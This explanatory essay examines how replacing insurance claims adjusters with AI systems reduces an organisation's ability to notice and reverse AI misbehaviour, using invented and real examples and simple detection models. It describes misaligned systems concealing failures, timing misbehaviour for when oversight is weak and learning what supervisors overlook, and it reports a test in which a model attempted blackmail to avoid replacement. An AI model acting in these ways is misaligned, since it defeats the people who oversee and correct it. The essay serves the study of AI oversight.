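# Automation and the Loss of Staff Who Could Notice or Reverse AI Misbehavior

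## What employees notice and repair when machines do the work

Employees watch the work while they do it, and they maintain the ability to do it by hand. Organisations that automate a job usually compare only the machine's output with that of the people it replaces. An organisation that replaces employees with an AI system may therefore lose both the people who would have seen the system misbehave and the skill to carry on without it. If it loses both, a fault that staff would once have caught within a week could run for months or become permanent.

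### A claims office before and after

A hypothetical insurer's office has forty adjusters, who decide what the insurer owes after a crash, fire or storm. When a customer phones about a burst pipe, one employee takes the report. Another visits the house or studies photographs, checks the policy and authorises a payment. Two years later, an AI voice agent takes such calls, other AI tools classify the claims, analyse the photographs and send the money, and five adjusters remain to handle large or disputed losses.

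The forty and the five are invented, but real insurers have moved in this direction. The chief executive of Travelers, a large US insurer, told analysts in January 2026 that staff in its claim call centres had fallen by a third and that four centres would become two, as Carrier Management (2026) reported. More than half of all claims qualified for straight-through processing, in which software handles a claim from report to payment. Customers with eligible claims chose it about two-thirds of the time, so it handled a third of all claims or somewhat more. The company had also just introduced an AI voice agent to take first reports by phone. By June, OpenAI (2026), which supplies the technology, described the assistant as "fully autonomous" and in use across the country. Callers can still ask for a live specialist at any point, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking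 Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026). Lemonade, an insurer that has promised automation since its founding, had gone further. Taylor (2026), in *You Know Who Really Hates AI?*, put the automated share of its claims at roughly 55 per cent.

### What the adjusters did besides adjusting

Taylor interviewed Ahmad Jackson, who worked in claims at a major insurer when it began using AI to handle initial loss reports. Jackson and his colleagues began receiving claims that the software had miscategorized, and they rerouted them by hand. He also found invented details in AI summaries of claims, sometimes only after he had repeated them to a claimant or an attorney, who was furious. A former adjuster told Taylor that a smudge on an attorney's document can cause a misreading and then a wrong payment.

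These witnesses have a stake in the matter. Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, found that 98 per cent of adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative, but its data also show that reviews become more negative about AI when workers expect layoffs. The interviews show that adjusters catch some errors, but they don't give a rate.

Taylor reports that customers often don't realise AI caused a mistake and blame the adjuster. Although this is unfair to the adjuster, it helps the insurer, because the complaint reaches someone who can open the file and compare it with the customer's account. In the office with five adjusters, the same complaint may go to the voice agent.

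Adjusters also receive improper instructions, and occasionally one reports them. After Hurricane Katrina hit the US Gulf Coast in 2005, State Farm ordered adjusters to classify wind damage as flood damage, which shifted the cost to the federal government. Two adjusters, sisters Cori and Kerri Rigsby, exposed the fraud, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Supreme Court Upholds Hurricane Katrina Fraud Verdict Against State Farm* (2016). They won their case in 2013, eight years after the storm, as Sherman notes in *Justices uphold Katrina fraud verdict*. Their complaint, which JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds Hurricane Katrina fraud ruling against State Farm* (2016) quotes, alleged that other adjusters had the same instruction, so having staff did little by itself to guarantee that anyone would report it. Still, if an AI system classified damage as its operator configured it to, there would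 be no witness unless its developer had trained it to object and somebody read the objection.

A less clear-cut dispute followed Hurricane Ian in Florida. Several adjusters said that insurers had altered their repair estimates; one of them, Jordan Lee, counted 44 changed estimates out of 46, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida’s Heritage Stock Price Drops After ’60 Minutes’ Report on Adjusters* (2024). Heritage, one of the insurers accused, denied any fraud. Its chief executive said that in a sample of 10,000 claims the company had revised 42 per cent downward and 26 per cent upward, according to Coverager's *Heritage Insurance vs. 60 Minutes*. Whoever is right, Lee could raise the question only by comparing the insurer's final estimates with Lee's own independent ones.

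Employees also know how to settle claims when the software is off, and written procedures cover less of this than managers may think. In *Communities of practice*, an essay from 1991, Wenger (2023) described a year of fieldwork in the claim processing centre of a large insurer, where he trained and worked as a processor. He found that the processors' ability to do the job depended much more on their shared memories, routines and improvisations than on the company's official procedures. Know-how that people use but have not written down is called tacit knowledge. Wenger studied a single centre, long before current AI, but if he was right about it, a manual left behind by the last processors would omit most of what they knew.

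Experienced adjusters also train new ones, but insurers are recruiting fewer people to train. *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that postings for junior adjusters have fallen by close to 50 per cent since early 2024, compared with 15 per cent for entry-level jobs overall, while senior postings remain around 80 per cent above their 2017 level. The decline in junior hiring threatens skill formation, the process by which newcomers acquire a skill. The claims chief of the insurer MSIG USA is more hopeful, predicting that technology could greatly speed up an adjuster's development (Snape, 2026, *Can AI turn a three-year claims adjuster into a 20-year veteran?*). Nobody has yet had time to test this forecast on a cohort of adjusters who learned this way.

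### When the system pursues the wrong thing

Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system so that no person routinely does it. In the example, the insurer has delegated first reports and simple payments, and it wants the system to pay what the insurer owes under each policy. Suppose the system's developers tuned it to close claims quickly. Low offers close claims quickly if most claimants accept them, so the system makes low offers. The office now runs a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intend, whether or not it hides this.

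Noticing means that a person or a tool detects that a system is misbehaving and reports it. An adjuster who sees a run of low offers but doesn't report them has not noticed in this sense. If the insurer then wants to switch the system off, its options depend on its take-back capacity, which is its ability to run the function acceptably without the system. Five adjusters cannot do the work of forty even in an ordinary week, and a catastrophe can generate more than 100,000 claims in days, according to OpenAI's account of Travelers.

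The insurer has to correct misbehavior within its correction window, which is the time between the start of the misbehavior and the point at which it can no longer be stopped or undone at acceptable cost. An underpaid claimant can receive a second cheque a few months later, but after some years the claimant may have sold the house unrepaired, and the insurer can no longer inspect the damage. Errors also accumulate quickly at a large insurer. Travelers handled 1.5 million claims in 2025, and at an insurer of that size, a system that mishandled one claim in fifty would add about 2,500 bad decisions every month.

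Staff's chances of noticing and repairing a problem depend on what has gone wrong. Ordinary error, such as the misread smudge, does not make a system misaligned, and it is the easiest to catch because the evidence is in a single file. Even so, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work.

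Drift from the intended goal is harder for an individual adjuster to notice, because each low offer might be defensible and only the pattern across offers reveals the problem. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where people study aggregate behavior over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. An analyst with good payment data may well detect drift better than forty adjusters. But the analyst has to measure the right quantity, and adjusters who talk to claimants are one source of the suspicion that offers on roofs, for example, have become too low.

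Deliberate concealment is worse still, because the system then shapes the evidence that reaches its overseers. Citing earlier research, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, can give reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions, or file reports that conceal failures. An adjuster who reads only the system's summaries has almost no chance of detecting this, but one who visits the house has some, because the evidence there does not come from the system. But a capable system could behave well on the claims it expects someone to inspect, so staff are probably least able to catch misbehavior where it matters most.

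### The argument in five steps

Theorists of human disempowerment extend the following argument to whole economies and governments. For one office it runs like this.

1. The insurer delegates most claims and staff leave, through layoffs or because nobody fills their posts. Employment statistics, job postings and company announcements can test this.
2. Fewer people see the system's work, so noticing takes longer or never happens. The most useful evidence is a collection of past faults that records who or what caught each one: an employee, a customer, an auditor, a software alarm.
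3. Skill and tacit knowledge decay. Departing staff take their know-how with them, and those who stay suffer skill erosion, the loss through lack of practice of a skill they once had. Experiments can measure unaided performance, which is how well people do the task with the AI absent, before and after a period of use.
4. Switching the system off becomes costly. Outages, drills and cases of companies that took work back reveal how costly.
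5. Misbehavior lasts longer, and some of it outlasts the correction window. A direct test would compare how long similar faults ran in well-staffed and thinly staffed organisations. Where no such comparison exists, formal models can at least show how the answer depends on detection rates and the speed of skill loss.

With fewer people watching, an insurer takes longer to notice a problem, and with fewer skilled staff, it takes longer to fix it. It could avoid one delay and still have the other. An AI monitor, an AI system that watches the work of other AI systems, might flag the low offers within a day, but the insurer might still have nobody to settle claims the next morning. An insurer that had kept its experienced staff, even with no claims to handle, could return the work to them at once, but only if someone told them about the problem.

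The evidence that staff are leaving US insurance is fairly strong. Rodriguez reports that employment in claims adjusting fell by about 21 per cent in the year to May 2026. Acrisure, an insurance broker, cut 2,250 jobs that May and cited AI (Green, *AI is cutting insurance jobs*, 2026). The travel insurer Allianz Partners plans to cut as many as 1,800 as it adopts AI (Claims Journal, *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs*, 2026). It is less clear that insurers will employ fewer people overall. Rodriguez also cites a survey in which 49 per cent of insurers expected to add staff over the next year and only 11 per cent expected to cut staff, and suggests that demand may be shifting toward experienced workers.

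### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea that automation erodes the skill people need to step in is much older than current AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers who think the human operator is unreliable automate whatever they can, and the operator is left with whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator usually still has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

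Taking over requires practice that the operator no longer gets. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level quickly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may now perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to be asked to take over when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Their knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The five remaining adjusters likewise learned on thousands of routine claims, but their successors will start with the disputed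 ones.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also stop checking a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time, a habit now known as automation complacency. And if the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for judging those decisions. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Automatic control can even hide a developing failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so much of the time available to correct the failure may pass before anything looks odd.

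Her remedies depended on the cost of stopping. If shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process has to continue, as with an aircraft in flight, operators need regular practice, either through a short period of manual control in every shift or on a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators have so little to do each day.

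Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and measures nothing itself. Many of its cases involve seconds or minutes, while an adjuster has days. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed, so her points about timing and reflexes apply only weakly to an office. Her point about knowledge growing through use applies much better. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review based on case studies from three domains, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

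### Absent staff and nominal supervisors

An insurer can lose effective human oversight without dismissing anyone. Suppose it keeps all forty adjusters but has each of them approve several hundred of the system's decisions a day. They become nominal supervisors, who are supposed to oversee the system but in practice approve whatever it decides. Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. People who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention, an effect known as "approval fatigue", and extended use of the system also weakens the judgement they would need to object. Their article is a position paper, and its evidence on agents comes largely from software developers, so the size of the effect among adjusters is unknown.

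Inattention is only part of the problem. Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. An adjuster may spot a low offer but be unable to change it, or may have to miss a daily quota to open the file. Such adjusters are responsible for offers they lack the power to correct, while the insurer believes that forty people are checking them.

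An insurer that has let all its adjusters go knows that nobody is checking the work, so it has a reason to buy alarms, commission audits or set up an AI monitor. An insurer with nominal supervisors may feel safe enough to do none of this. But those supervisors still know the policies and one another, and for some time they could probably take the work back. They are also easier to turn into real supervisors, for example through the measures Mitchell and colleagues propose: rotating people before their attention fails, building deliberate pauses into the software and setting aside work that preserves their skill in the domain. An insurer without adjusters must find and train new ones before people can take over or supervise the work. Employment statistics would show the lost jobs but not whether the remaining adjusters approve everything. To find that out, an insurer would have to slip known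 errors into the day's files and count how many the adjusters catch.

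## Arguments that link delegation to AI with lost chances of correction

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made an early and influential version of the argument in a March 2019 blog post, *What failure looks like*. He described two slower forms of AI catastrophe, meant to replace the popular image of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

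In the first story, organisations get what they can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and machine learning widens this gap because it can search a huge number of strategies for those that improve the measure. For a while, people notice when the measure diverges from the goal, and they choose a better measure or forbid the worst tricks. As the systems grow more complex, these corrections become too hard for people to make unaided, so they automate them too. Christiano thought there might never be a point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

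In the second story, training produces some systems that seek influence. Such a system would perform well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. It would stay useful and look harmless until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems, and the post argues its case without data.

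Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, moved the argument from AI systems to the institutions that use them. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through voting, strikes and consumer choice, and partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it cannot neglect them too badly. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI systems did most of the work, they argue, every institution would move some way in that direction, even if no AI system plotted anything.

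They expect competition to drive the change, because a company that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and individuals stop paying to develop a skill once they expect machines to take it over. The skill can start to disappear before any machine can do the job. The fall in postings for junior adjusters would fit this pattern, although it could have other causes.

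### Employees who can object, refuse or report

Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials apply the law with some discretion and that soldiers can refuse an order. Companies also depend on their staff's cooperation. If an insurer told forty adjusters to underpay claims, any of them might argue, stall or call a regulator, whereas it could make an AI system underpay by changing a setting. Kulveit and colleagues say governments will want AI administrators partly because these systems, if successfully controlled, do not challenge authority out of personal conviction. Managers may like the same quality, and it removes a check on them.

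Employees' ability to refuse instructions can be a check on misaligned AI systems as well as on managers. When people carry out a system's decisions, the system depends on their cooperation, as a manager does. For example, an insurance adjuster who has to sign a strange settlement can refuse. If another AI system issues the payment instead, no adjuster has the chance to refuse.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault, and at least two-thirds first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date known, it typically lasted about three years, so having a witness inside the organisation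 did not guarantee a quick correction.

These cases cannot show how often employees speak up, because the sample contains only people who did, most of them famous. They suggest that outsiders seldom replace insiders as a source. About 80 per cent of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. An employer that stops hiring juniors may therefore keep most of its likely whistleblowers for some years but run short later, when nobody has been promoted to replace them.

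An AI system could also report misconduct, but *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that its position differs from an employee's. The paper describes an AI agent as having at least two masters, the producer that built it and the people who use it. The agent could report its user to the producer, or the producer to somebody else. An employer can punish a whistleblower, but the producer can monitor the agent and directly alter its behavior, so it could train away the tendency to report.

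### Why one decision creates two dangers

Delegating work to an AI system gives it more to control and removes people who could correct it. In principle, an employer could automate the work and still keep staff who are practiced at doing it, as Bainbridge recommended for processes that cannot stop. But much of the saving that justifies the system comes from the wages of the people who could check it or take over from it, so keeping them removes part of the reason for delegating.

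When an AI system decides insurance claims wrongly, the total number of wrong decisions is roughly the number it makes each month times the number of months before somebody stops it. Delegating more claims to the system can increase both. Suppose an insurer triples the share of claims that its system decides, and the loss of staff triples the time needed for correction. The same kind of fault would then produce nine times as many wrong decisions. It is therefore a mistake to assess the system's reach and the quality of the backup separately. Organisations with the most to lose from a fault will often also be the least able to stop it.

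Christiano came close to this argument in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), who asked why people would find it hard to "un-delegate" work. Christiano answered that if AI is by far the most efficient way to get something done, there may be nobody else to give the work to, and that if the systems have become powerful enough, they could stop people from taking it back. Only the second reason depends on the system resisting, so the first applies to any system people depend on, including a well-behaved one.

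### A system that seeks power

Suppose the insurer's system is disposed to gain control over more money and decisions than its owner would knowingly grant. According to Christiano, it would behave well as long as people could replace it. Because it performs well, the insurer gives it larger claims and leaves vacancies unfilled. Efforts to find and suppress such systems work only while the people or tools involved have some advantage in understanding. Testing for good behavior may even reward the systems that are best at appearing good.

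According to *What failure looks like*, the system's incentives change when people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. Take-back capacity therefore lets an organisation repair damage and, while it lasts, also gives a power-seeking system a reason to behave. A system that openly misbehaved would lose its position if forty adjusters could resume work at short notice, but it might gain from misbehaving if only five were left. Such a system would tend to start misbehaving when little time remained for correction, so its good record until then would be weak evidence of safety.

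One insurer's system probably couldn't resist its owner, who could cancel the contract and hire a competitor. The scenario becomes serious when many organisations depend on similar systems that fail together, leaving no working competitor and no pool of trained people. Christiano thought this would most likely happen during a war, a natural disaster or a major cyberattack, when recovery is hardest.

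Whether misaligned systems would seek power to this degree is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that misalignment in the ordinary sense is not enough, and that the case for such power-seeking requires systems that see far too little wrong with disempowering people or that value some other goal so strongly that it outweighs the harm. A claims system that makes low offers to close files quickly need not meet either condition.

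### Systems that drift with no such aim

In the other version of the argument, the AI systems don't resist correction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a society can drift away from what people want even while every AI system follows its instructions. For example, each large insurer might tell one system to keep payments slightly below the industry average and another to reduce complaints. The average would then fall a little every quarter, and complaints would fall too because complaining had become tedious. Each system would be doing what its owner asked, so none would be misaligned individually, but no owner would have intended payments to fall so far.

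Delegation still does harm in two ways. As the systems decide more claims, more payments follow the falling average. Experienced adjusters are also leaving, and their own estimates of what a damaged roof costs to repair provided an independent standard for judging the offers. Kulveit and colleagues note that people often lack this kind of outside reference point for measuring how far such systems have moved.

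The chance for correction disappears as going back becomes more expensive. An insurer that alone returned to the old payments would have to charge more than its rivals, and one that wanted people to set offers again would have to find and train them. Christiano told Filan that this kind of drift was the default picture. He compared it to the situation of a rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything and who cannot find out whom to hold responsible.

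Drift can begin before the staff leave. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If such a team is faster, the market will favour it even if its work reflects the assistant's values more than the person's. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that after some tipping point it would no longer make sense to rely on human decisions, and people would then lose the skill of making them. So an adjuster at the insurer may still sign every settlement but gradually stop forming an opinion about it.

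### How the remaining staff become weaker supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Besides fatigue and fading skill, they describe a training loop in which weak supervision makes the system worse as well as letting its errors through. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents by completed tasks and user approval. A tired adjuster might approve a settlement because the summary reads well, even though an alert one would reject it as poorly supported. If the vendor counts that approval as a success, the next version of the system will tend to produce smoother summaries, which tired adjusters approve even faster.

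If developers reward an AI system for human approval, and supervisors no longer check its work carefully before approving it, the system could learn which faults people overlook, even though nobody designed it to. An agent that can predict what its supervisor is unlikely to inspect can choose plans and explanations that keep a problem out of view.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop potential, and their evidence concerns parts of it, such as users who prefer agreeable models and agents that conceal failures. They suggest that developers could break the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure before training on them. The skills of the people in the loop may also decline less than the argument supposes. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point to reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills.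 They regard it as an open question whether generative AI will be different, since it takes over reasoning as well as arithmetic.

Even attentive supervisors retire. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model human expertise as a stock that people add to by learning and that decays over time. They call the threat to its renewal the "missing junior loop": companies automate the routine work on which beginners used to learn, and so fail to produce the experts who would later check the machines. With the symbols simplified, their equation is:

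Growth of expertise = δ · E^γ · (W + σP)^(1−γ) − d · S

Here S is the present stock of expertise, E is time spent in education, W is time spent on routine work and P is time spent in simulated practice. The fidelity of the simulation, σ, ranges from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as real work). The weight of education relative to practice is set by γ, which lies between 0 and 1, δ is the speed of learning and d is the rate of decay.

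Because education and practice multiply each other, neither can fully replace the other. If beginners do no routine work and have no simulator, no new expertise forms however long they study. If γ = ½, for example, cutting routine work to a quarter of its former level without simulation halves the flow of new expertise, and the stock eventually settles at half its former level. With a simulator of fidelity ½, a trainee adjuster would need sixty hours of simulated claims to replace thirty hours of real ones.

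The equation expresses an assumption about how people learn, and the values in the example are invented. Its last term is still useful for thinking about timing. Because the existing stock decays slowly, a company could stop training beginners for years before it noticed a shortage. Catalini and colleagues also suggest a solution, which is to have AI generate simulations that teach faster than ordinary experience. The claims chief at MSIG USA predicted something similar for adjusters. But somebody would have to pay for the trainees' time, which routine work used to cover.

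Senior staff face what the same paper calls the "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an AI system, the correction can become training data, so supervising the system helps automate the expert's own job. In the model, a company's knowledge grows partly in proportion to the hours its experts spend on such work, multiplied by the rate at which its systems capture what they do. Experts might gain by withholding their knowledge as a group, but an expert who refuses alone gains little, because another with similar experience will accept the paid work.

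Training a model on employees' tacit knowledge can help or hurt an organisation that may one day need to take work back. An insurer, for example, could use the logged corrections to teach new adjusters what was once tacit. But if the knowledge survives only inside the trained model, the insurer loses access to it when it switches the model off.

### Objection: misalignment does the work

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, disputes the premise that delegation is dangerous even when AI systems do what their owners want. If the systems were aligned, the few people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask them for honest warnings and would have strong selfish reasons to act on them. Most other people might lose influence, but it would go to that elite. The author guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is a tenth as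 likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Another doubt in the notes is whether systems could remain slightly misaligned for long, which Carl Shulman had raised with Christiano in 2019. On this argument, fairly well aligned AI would help people build better aligned AI and undo earlier damage. If people had already lost the power to reverse things, they would go on to lose nearly everything.

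A commenter defending Kulveit and colleagues replied that AI systems inside an institution would serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge. Similarly, British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government uses them. Another reader answered that kings lost their power through revolts and beheadings, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The notes also attempt the best case for the other side, in which companies sell flattering AI because customers dislike hard truths, and describe it as more convincing than expected but still not a major threat.

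The objection is strong against the claim that delegation alone would disempower everybody, but much weaker against the narrower claim about correction, which concerns how long an already misaligned system will run. According to the notes, people can also respond to gradual problems as they emerge. That is a reasonable hope, but it assumes that somebody notices the problem and can still do the work another way, and delegation may make both less likely.

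### Objection: a deceptive system would fool the staff too

If a system is much more capable than the people around it and tries to deceive them, forty adjusters may have no better chance of catching it than five. This is an objection to the premise that losing staff delays the discovery of misbehavior. Christiano's own argument supports the objection, since a system that can outthink the people trying to suppress it can avoid detection.

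But systems do not start at that level, and some misbehavior cannot stay hidden from the people it affects. Catalini and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 learned that a fictional company was about to replace it. When blackmail was the only way to avoid being replaced, the model attempted it in 84 to 96 per cent of runs. The scenario was artificial, but blackmail works only if the victim knows about it, and an employee who receives such a threat can report it.

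The objection also does little to weaken the argument that staff could take work back from an AI system. Even if the first warning came from a bank, a whistleblower at the AI developer or another company's disaster, skilled staff would shorten the time from that warning to a working replacement, provided that the system could not block the change. The case for keeping staff therefore rests mainly on their ability to do the work when the system is among the most capable deceivers, and also on their ability to notice misbehavior when it is weaker or clumsier.

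*What failure looks like* argues that if people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to prepare for a large one. Alert staff could therefore make a system look safer than it is, unless someone counts the faults they catch.

### Objection: people are poor supervisors

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that having a supervisor gives a false sense of security and helps agencies justify flawed tools. Green has not softened this view much. In comments that Hindi (2025) reports, he observed that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Margondai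 and colleagues also report that, in experiments on joint decisions, people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone, though most of those experiments used systems older and simpler than current ones.

Green's criticism undermines the premise that staff would have caught the errors if they had stayed. It is convincing for staff who supervise the system in name only. If forty adjusters already approve whatever the system decides, dismissing thirty-five of them would do little to reduce the chance that someone notices an error.

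However, Green defines oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement at the moment of decision. Employees also find faults when they reroute a misfiled claim, take an angry call or compare this month's offers with last year's. The evidence on judgement at the moment of decision is also mixed. Green acknowledges that child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. Those screeners still took the calls and could consult other records, so they had something to compare the score with.

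Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that any planned human supervision works, and submit its case for public review. This would reduce the burden on individual supervisors, but the agency would still need people who understood the work well enough to make and test that case. The objection therefore counts heavily against measuring safety by the number of supervisors, but much less against keeping people who do some of the work themselves.

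### Objection: companies will keep the checks they need

One objection is to the argument's first step, from delegation to the loss of people and skills. An insurer that cannot tell a good settlement from a bad one will lose money and customers, so it has reason to keep enough adjusters. Some companies have already reversed automation that went too far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios model only the feedback that reinforces a risk and leave out workers who organise, voters who react and institutions that resist, all of which have redirected earlier technologies.

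Catalini and colleagues reply that a company checks an AI system's work when checking costs less than the loss the company itself would otherwise expect. If other people would bear most of the loss, leaving the work unchecked can be more profitable. They measure the resulting hidden harm as the amount of work AI systems do, times the share that nobody verifies, times the share that departs from what people intended. If AI systems decide 100,000 claims for an insurer, nobody verifies 70 per cent of them, and 2 per cent of decisions depart from the insurer's policy, the result is 1,400 bad decisions. The calculation assumes that verification catches every bad decision, so the true number would be higher.

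Self-interest gives an insurer reason to catch only some of the errors in claims work. It will look hard for overpayments, because each one costs it money, but underpayments improve its results until a regulator or a court intervenes, and many claimants never discover them. A company may also have too little reason to train beginners, since a rival can hire them once they are useful. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, an insurer that pays for careful checking and training will be under pressure from cheaper rivals to stop.

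Still, the objection holds for many faults that quickly cost the company money and that it can trace to the system. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect reliable checking to become a competitive advantage and some companies to sell guarantees on what AI systems produce. Self-interest offers much less protection where the harm falls on outsiders or takes years to appear. They also want liability rules to make companies bear more of the cost of the harm they cause. If insurers had to repay old underpayments with interest, for instance, they would have a reason to employ somebody who could find those errors.

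## Models of detection, skill loss and recovery

An organisation corrects a misaligned system in time only if three things go right. Somebody has to notice the misbehavior within the correction window, managers have to act on the report, and the organisation has to be able to run the function with the system switched off. The chance of timely correction is therefore a product:

Chance of timely correction = N × A × R

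N is the chance that a person or tool notices the fault within the window. A is the chance that managers act in time once they have a report. R is the chance that the organisation can then run the function without the system, which depends on its take-back capacity. Because the formula multiplies the three chances, one very low value keeps the result low. The formula applies to faults that the organisation can stop only by switching the system off. R hardly matters if the vendor can repair the system overnight.

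### An invented example: forty adjusters, then four

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the claims system starts making low offers and the insurer has six months to stop it. Each of forty adjusters has a 0.5 per cent chance per month of noticing and reporting the problem, independently of the others, and so a 0.995 probability of not reporting it that month. Forty adjusters over six months make 240 adjuster-months, so the probability that nobody reports it is 0.995^240, or about 30 per cent. N, the probability that at least one adjuster does, is therefore about 70 per cent.

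If the office shrinks to five adjusters and one retires, the remaining four provide 24 adjuster-months over six months, and N falls to 1 − 0.995^24, about 11 per cent. Four adjusters would take almost three years to reach an even chance of a report, which forty reach within three and a half months. To match the larger office, each of the four would need a monthly chance of nearly 5 per cent.

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses similar arithmetic to estimate how long a conspiracy could stay secret. If n people each have a chance p of exposing it in a given week, the weekly chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Because n can change over time, the method also covers an office that is losing staff. An insurer with forty adjusters for three months and four for the next three would have 132 adjuster-months and a 48 per cent chance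 of a report.

Grimes set p at about 8 in 100 million per week, a deliberately low figure for people who want to keep a secret. At that rate, the chance of a report from the forty adjusters within six months would be less than 1 in 10,000. Adjusters have less reason to keep quiet about a faulty system, but the result depends heavily on p, and the 0.5 per cent used here is a guess.

Suppose the insurer gives the four adjusters an AI monitor with a 60 per cent chance of catching the fault within six months. If the monitor is independent of the adjusters, the probability that the adjusters and the monitor all miss the fault is 0.89 × 0.40, so N recovers to about 65 per cent. The table adds invented values for A and R.

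| Office | N | A | R | Chance of timely correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 adjusters | 70% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| 4 adjusters | 11% | 80% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 adjusters and an AI monitor | 65% | 80% | 20% | 10% |

The monitor restores most of the lost chance of noticing, but the chance of timely correction remains a fifth of what it was. Even a perfect monitor would raise the chance of timely correction only to 16 per cent, because A and R would stay the same.

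Keeping A at 80 per cent in the smaller office is probably too high, because managers who know that four adjusters cannot handle the claims have a reason to doubt the report, or to ask for more evidence before they switch anything off. The monitor could also do harm if it made managers feel safe enough to dismiss more staff. Scott Sagan called this kind of response overcompensation when he argued that adding guards to a site can make it less secure. His other two mechanisms were common-mode error, in which one failure defeats several safeguards at once, and social shirking, in which guards leave the work to one another. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

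### When everyone misses the same fault

The forty adjusters are unlikely to be independent. If they all rely on the same AI summary, a misleading summary hides the low offers from all of them. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the fault leaves any trace in what adjusters see. If it does, each adjuster has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it each month, and if it doesn't, nobody can report it. Each adjuster's average chance is still 0.5 per cent a month, but N drops from 70 to 46 per cent, and hiring more adjusters could never raise it above 50 per cent.

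The same change barely affects the office of four, which stays at about 11 per cent. Shared information therefore mainly reduces the benefit of having many people. A calculation that assumes independence will exaggerate what an insurer loses when it dismisses adjusters who all saw the same information.

People may also try less hard when they know somebody else is checking. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants who monitored an automated system in pairs and expected only the team's result to count found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, so pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people alone, and pairs did better than one person.

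Assuming that people miss faults independently can also underestimate how many they catch together. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search simulated mammograms for a rare letter E hidden in visual noise. People working alone found 39.8 per cent of the targets, so two independent searchers should have found about 64 per cent. Pairs who could not see each other's marks found 70.9 per cent. These were small laboratory groups, and the searchers knew what they were looking for, whereas adjusters facing an unfamiliar fault would not. Still, adjusters who gather their own evidence, by visiting a house or speaking to a claimant, are more like Cymek's pairs than like forty readers of one summary.

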